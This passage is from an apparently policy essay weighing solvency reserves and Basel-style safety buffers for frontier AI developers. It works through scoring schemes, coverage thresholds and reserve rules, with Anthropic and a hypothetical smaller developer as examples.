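One early critic objected that banks need capital because their failures directly cost other people money, whereas people worried about AI mostly fear deaths or extinction. The trader agreed that those dangers matter more, but said the financial cost is the part policymakers can control. He preferred a reserve to fines because a company has little reason to save for a fine it may never receive. He also suggested charging the businesses that use risky models, so that developers would compete on safety to win customers.

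### Mehta's safety buffers

Mehta's proposal borrows the structure of Basel III but almost none of its financial requirements. A developer with a riskier model would have to do more testing, accept more outside audits and restrict what the model can access. The proposal covers models that developers use internally, since these are often the most capable and the least regulated.

The riskiness of a model depends on a measure called Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR):

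ECAR = training compute × autonomy × reach

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Autonomy is scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system in the industry. Reach is also scored from 0 to 1 and describes how many users and other systems the model could affect.

Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) measure how thoroughly experts have tried to make the model misbehave:

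CRTH = the sum, over all testers, of hours × independence × access

Independence is scored up to 1, with low scores for testers employed by the developer. Access is scored 1 for testers who can examine the model's internal workings and 0.2 for those who can only send it ordinary requests.

The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and describes how consistently a model refuses harmful requests, follows its rules and limits its use of tools under pressure from testers. Mehta gives no formula for the score.

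The paper applies all three to an invented research assistant, Model X, with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, an autonomy score of 0.70 and a reach of 0.15. These give an ECAR of 3.15 × 10²⁵. Because the developer has disclosed only some of the model's capabilities, the regulator uses the upper end of the plausible range for each score, 0.85 and 0.25. This raises the ECAR to 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the 5 × 10²⁵ threshold for the top risk tier, so incomplete disclosure leads to stricter controls for the developer.

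Top-tier models need at least 1,000 weighted hours of testing.

| Who tested Model X | Hours | Independence | Access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| **Total** | **1,680** | | | **588** |

Model X also has an ARS of 0.62, below the required 0.75, because it becomes less reliable during long tasks. The developer would have to isolate it from most of the network, stop it from writing to the company's software pipeline, add no new users or tools, and submit to an independent evaluation.

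The developer could meet the testing requirement with another 1,373 hours from its own team, which would cost less than $700,000 at an assumed $500 an hour. The restrictions and the delay would matter more to a rich developer than this cost. Mehta would reduce the credit for repeating old tests, which would make it harder to reach 1,000 hours this way.

Because autonomy is measured against the industry's best, a model's score can fall without the model becoming any safer. If a rival built a system twice as autonomous as today's best, Model X's upper score would fall from 0.85 to about 0.43, and it would drop out of the top tier. The industry's most autonomous model would always score 1, however much autonomy improved. Mehta considers this moving scale appropriate for a rule about the whole industry, but an absolute scale would be better for detecting growing danger.

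Mehta would also designate some developers as Systemically Important AI Institutions, a category modeled on the one for the largest global banks. It would cover developers whose failure or compromise would damage the wider AI industry because of their models' capabilities, their share of computing power or how many other systems depend on them. They would face stricter requirements based on the whole company as well as on each model. Requirements would tighten when capabilities were improving quickly across the industry and relax when progress slowed.

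The paper lists seven ways the system could fail.

| Possible failure | Mehta's main remedies |
|---|---|
| Developers gain influence over the regulator | Waiting periods before officials can join developers; technical experts on the regulator's staff |
| The government misuses its power over developers | Limits on how it uses their data; court review; laws that expire unless renewed |
| Compliance costs protect large developers | Lighter duties for small ones; grants and free compliance tools |
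| Countries adopt different rules | A shared minimum standard; links to export controls |
| Strict rules slow useful research or push it underground | Cover only frontier projects and major computing suppliers |
| Developers race to beat new limits or hide their progress | Gradual changes; penalties for false reports |
| Developers manipulate the scores | Standard scoring tables; outside audits |

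Mehta proposes starting with a voluntary trial, because no US agency has the legal power to run the full system. The paper's thresholds are illustrative, and it reports no experiments. Mehta acknowledges that the system could provide "false assurance" by making rough estimates look rigorous. A cash reserve could also provide false assurance if a developer presents it as proof that its models are safe.

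### Whom would a solvency rule cover?

A solvency rule has to apply to companies, because a model has no debts or cash. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes a general case for regulating frontier AI at the company level. It suggests covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. It does not propose a capital requirement.

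They favor a spending threshold partly because thresholds based on a model's training compute can miss dangerous models. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, outperformed many larger models at coding and mathematics in 2024 but was probably too small to be covered by the California bill lawmakers had just debated. A company's spending also changes more slowly than its models do.

A developer could try to stay below $1 billion by splitting its research among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one. Few companies work at the frontier, so such an attempt would be easy to spot.

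The threshold would exempt Halyard, which spends $500 million a year on training compute and at most another $300 million on research staff, but a lower one might not. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for federal safety rules from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, covers developers that have started training a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and spent $100 million on training in the past year. It would cover Halyard as soon as the company started training a model that large. The lower threshold makes more sense for a solvency rule, because a developer with a powerful model and little cash is the most likely to lose control of its weights in bankruptcy.

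### What counts toward the reserve, and who holds it?

The reserve should consist of cash and short-term government bonds. Credit lines shouldn't count, since a lender can refuse to lend once a developer breaks its loan conditions. Shares in other AI companies shouldn't count either, since they would probably fall in value at the same time as the developer's sales. Anthropic would lose little from this restriction. Cash and short-term investments made up $131.7 billion of its $147.4 billion in total assets at the end of June, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026).

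If the rule also required a minimum amount of equity, as the rule for clearing houses does, it would need to treat convertible notes as shares, because otherwise a rising valuation could put a developer in breach. CNN Chile reports that such notes and similar instruments added $94.3 billion to Anthropic's losses in the first nine months of 2026.

The right design depends on what the money is for.

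| | Surviving a slump | Paying for a pause | Compensating victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the reserve | Months of costs | Months of unavoidable costs, minus revenue kept | Plausible harm to others |
| Who holds it | The developer | The developer, in a restricted account | A trust or insurer |
| When it can be spent | After a large fall in revenue | When the developer or a regulator halts training or sales | After a court award or an agreed trigger |

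A regulator could hold the money, but it could then withhold it to punish a developer it disliked, a kind of abuse Mehta warns about. An independent bank could hold the account instead and release the money automatically when the developer declared a pause. Outside evaluators could check that training had really stopped, to prevent a company that was merely short of cash from declaring a false pause.

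Regulators would also need to choose carefully how to penalize a developer that falls short. Limiting dividends, as bank rules do, would have little effect, and a fine would leave the developer with even less money. Regulators could instead stop it from signing new computing contracts or starting a larger training run until it had rebuilt the reserve. Those are the main ways a developer commits money it may not have.

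That penalty shouldn't apply immediately to a developer that has spent its reserve on a pause. If it did, managers would avoid using the reserve, as banks avoid using their buffers, because spending it could prevent them from resuming work. The rule could give the developer a year to rebuild the reserve.

### Three rules applied to Anthropic

Applying three possible rules to Anthropic shows how much the choice of rule matters. The revenue rule uses the trader's top rate of 20–35%. The cost rule requires six months of operating expenses, and the commitments rule requires a share of everything Anthropic has promised to pay suppliers. The last column assumes that revenue stays flat and Anthropic signs no new contracts. Under those assumptions, its money runs out around autumn 2030.

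| Rule | Reserve needed, $ billion | Share of September cash | Share of cash after the November sale | When the rule would start to bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of annualized revenue | 14 | 10% | 6% | Summer 2030 |
| 35% of annualized revenue | 24 | 18% | 10% | Summer 2030 |
| Six months of operating costs | 35 | 27% | 15% | Autumn 2029 |
| 10% of commitments | 90 | 68% | 38% | End of 2029 |
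| 20% of commitments | 180 | 137% | 76% | Autumn 2028 |
| 30% of commitments | 270 | 205% | 114% | Now |

"Cash" here includes short-term investments. It totals $132 billion in September and about $237 billion after the share sale. A rule binds when it requires more than the company has.

Anthropic's cash already meets the revenue and cost rules, and did so before the share sale. The commitments rule would require Anthropic to hold more cash today only if it set the required share of commitments above about 26%. At 20%, Anthropic would have failed the rule in September and passed it in November, and it could now sign about $284 billion of new contracts before reaching the limit.

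If Anthropic stopped growing, the revenue rule would start to bind only two to four months before the money ran out, because it doesn't account for rising computing bills. The cost rule would bind about a year before, since six months of costs would by then be about $69 billion. The commitments rule at 20% would bind about two years before.

The size of the reserve also depends heavily on which revenue figure the regulator uses. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives about 5,300 employees and revenue of more than $6.6 million per employee over the previous 12 months, which implies total revenue of about $35 billion. The revenue rule would require a reserve of $7 billion to $12 billion based on that figure, but at most $1.6 billion based on Anthropic's audited 2025 revenue.

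Anthropic's commitments are harder still to define.

| What the regulator counts | $ billion | 20% reserve, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| All purchase commitments and leases | 900.9 | 180 |
| Payments expected by the end of 2030 | 447.5 | 90 |
| Future minimum payments | 417 | 83 |
| Fixed or guaranteed amounts through June 2030 | 265.6 | 53 |
| Payments due within 12 months | 69.8 | 14 |

CNN Chile reports the amounts due within 12 months and by the end of 2030. Outlook Business' *Claude Maker Anthropic Files For IPO, Reveals $417 Bn Commitments* (2026) gives the figure for minimum payments, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) gives a Business Insider count of fixed or guaranteed amounts. These two figures are based on the October filing and predate Anthropic's own total. Without a precise legal definition, a developer's lawyers could reduce its reserve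 by more than nine-tenths.

The rules would also work differently in a slump. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic posts USD 80.7B loss despite revenue surge ahead of IPO* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that two customers supplied about a fifth of Anthropic's first-half revenue. If both left, the revenue rule would reduce the required reserve by about a fifth, freeing money just when Anthropic needed it. The cost and commitments rules would still require nearly as much as before, so a regulator would have to let Anthropic spend some of the reserve.

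The revenue rule would require the largest reserve during a boom. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter for a year, the required reserve would rise to between $63 billion and $111 billion. This timing is useful if the boom might end, because money is easiest to raise during a boom.

The cost rule would be the hardest of these for Halyard to meet in full. Halyard's $300 million of December cash would cover a 35% revenue reserve and exactly equal 10% of its $3 billion computing contract, but it would be $250 million short of six months' costs.

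### Would a reserve add to commercial pressure?

A developer without enough money would have to raise it, and investors might want faster growth in return. If investors valued Halyard at $1 billion before investing, it would have to sell them 20% of the company to raise the missing $250 million. If they wanted a 15% return and the reserve earned 4%, holding the full $550 million would cost investors about $60 million a year in forgone returns, about as much as Halyard spends on its safety team.

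The true cost is probably lower. A company that holds more safe assets is a less risky investment, so its shareholders should accept a lower return. They also still own the reserve unless Halyard has to spend it. But raising the money would put Halyard under pressure, and a rule that took effect suddenly could push it to release a model early to impress investors.

A regulator could reduce this risk by phasing in the rule over several years, but a developer might still have to raise money in a weak market. Anthropic easily raised money in such a market. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's shares began trading, the Nasdaq had fallen more than 11% since early October. A smaller developer with slower growth might have found few buyers.

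One advantage of a restricted reserve over ordinary cash is that the developer can't spend it on computing, so it won't pay for a larger and possibly more dangerous model. The rule would have to prevent the developer from borrowing against the reserve, since that would let the developer spend the money indirectly.

### Would the rule favor the richest companies?

Any fixed requirement is easier for Anthropic or Google to meet than for Halyard. If a parent company's cash counts, developers inside larger companies have a further advantage. Google, for example, could meet the requirement with money it already holds for other purposes. Mehta would address high compliance costs by placing lighter duties on small developers, and Ball and Ramakrishnan likewise argue that a high spending threshold protects startups.

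Those exemptions help companies far from the frontier, but not one that has just reached it. A developer whose research spending reached $1.1 billion might suddenly need a reserve of hundreds of millions of dollars. The requirement could instead apply only to costs above the threshold, which would give Halyard more time to raise money as it grew but less protection while it built its first frontier models.

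To limit the advantage of large companies, the rule could require a parent to put its AI subsidiary's reserve in a separate account. Otherwise the parent could spend the money on another part of its business. Google would still find it easier than an independent developer to fund a reserve, so the rule would probably still leave fewer independent developers. That loss would be easier to justify if the rule clearly improved safety, but nobody has yet shown that it would.

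### Could developers manipulate the requirement?

A reserve based on a model's chance of causing a disaster would depend on disputed estimates, which developers would have good reason to influence. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that rules covering only models with known dangerous properties would give developers an incentive not to look for those properties. A reserve that increased after a worrying test result would create the same incentive.

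Mehta's solution is to score a model more harshly when the regulator knows less about it. This reduces the benefit of avoiding tests, but to eliminate it, the penalty for uncertainty would have to be at least as large as the penalty for bad test results. Mehta's numbers are placeholders, so they can't show whether it would be that large.

The cost rule avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how dangerous a model is. But it also gives developers no reward for making a model safer. They could still manipulate the rule by borrowing cash the day before the regulator checked their balance and repaying it the day after. The regulator could prevent this by using the average balance over the quarter and requiring enough equity as well.

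Under a commitments rule, developers might replace promises to pay fixed amounts with arrangements that have no stated price, like those Anthropic leaves out of its published total. The regulator would need to estimate what developers would pay under these arrangements.

If the rule counted only the payments a developer couldn't avoid, developers would have a reason to negotiate more exit clauses, which also make a pause cheaper. For example, a 20% reserve on the full $120.5 billion of Anthropic's SpaceX contract would be about $24 billion. Counting only unavoidable payments would require far less once the contract's 90-day exit clause took effect.

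### Could developers move abroad?

A country can apply its rules to every company that sells there, so that a developer can't avoid an expensive rule just by moving its headquarters. The EU AI Act already covers foreign developers that offer models in Europe. Leaving the United States would also disrupt a company whose staff, customers and computing suppliers are mostly American.

The rule would usually cost a developer too little to justify moving. Anthropic already holds far more than the $35 billion it would need under the cost rule, so its extra cost would be close to zero. If it had to raise that $35 billion, and investors wanted a return 11 percentage points higher than the money could earn, the rule would cost it about $3.9 billion a year. Halyard would have more reason to leave than Anthropic.

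A rule based on sales would not reach a foreign developer that used its most dangerous model only for internal research. Mehta proposes a common minimum standard among the United States, the European Union and a third major jurisdiction, with export controls to discourage others from ignoring it. The US government could allow only developers that met the standard to obtain advanced chips. That might work while American companies dominate the supply, but it wouldn't help against a country that made its own chips.

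### Would a direct safety rule do more?

A direct safety rule can require a developer to run a test, fix a security flaw or stop training, whereas a solvency rule only makes sure the developer has enough money. ARI proposes that the federal government set minimum standards for developers' safety plans. Government examiners, modeled on the Federal Reserve teams that supervise the largest banks, would check whether each plan was good enough and whether the developer followed it.

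ARI would also require developers to report privately every quarter how much of their AI research they had automated. In an emergency, senior officials could halt development or order a company to withdraw a model. The order would end after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The standards would never fall below a level already set, so developers couldn't abandon safety commitments when competition increased.

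These powers would address a model's dangers much more directly than a cash requirement would. Anthropic meets the revenue and cost rules many times over and has still kept releasing models rapidly. ARI's plan has its own difficulties. Examiners would need to judge models that their developers don't fully understand, and the government would need to recruit people whom developers pay very well.

A safety regulator might still need developers to have reserves. Under ARI's proposal, a developer that disagreed with the regulator about whether a safeguard was adequate would have to stop work until they settled the dispute. ARI also says the Trump administration already regularly prevents the release of frontier models, under unspecified criteria. A developer may therefore have to pay for a delay it did not choose or plan for.

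If officials ordered Halyard to withdraw its models from sale, the company would run out of cash in the fourth month. Officials might hesitate to issue the order, or lift it too soon, because they would know it could bankrupt Halyard and put its model weights up for sale. With the $550 million that the cost rule requires, Halyard could pay its bills for more than six months.
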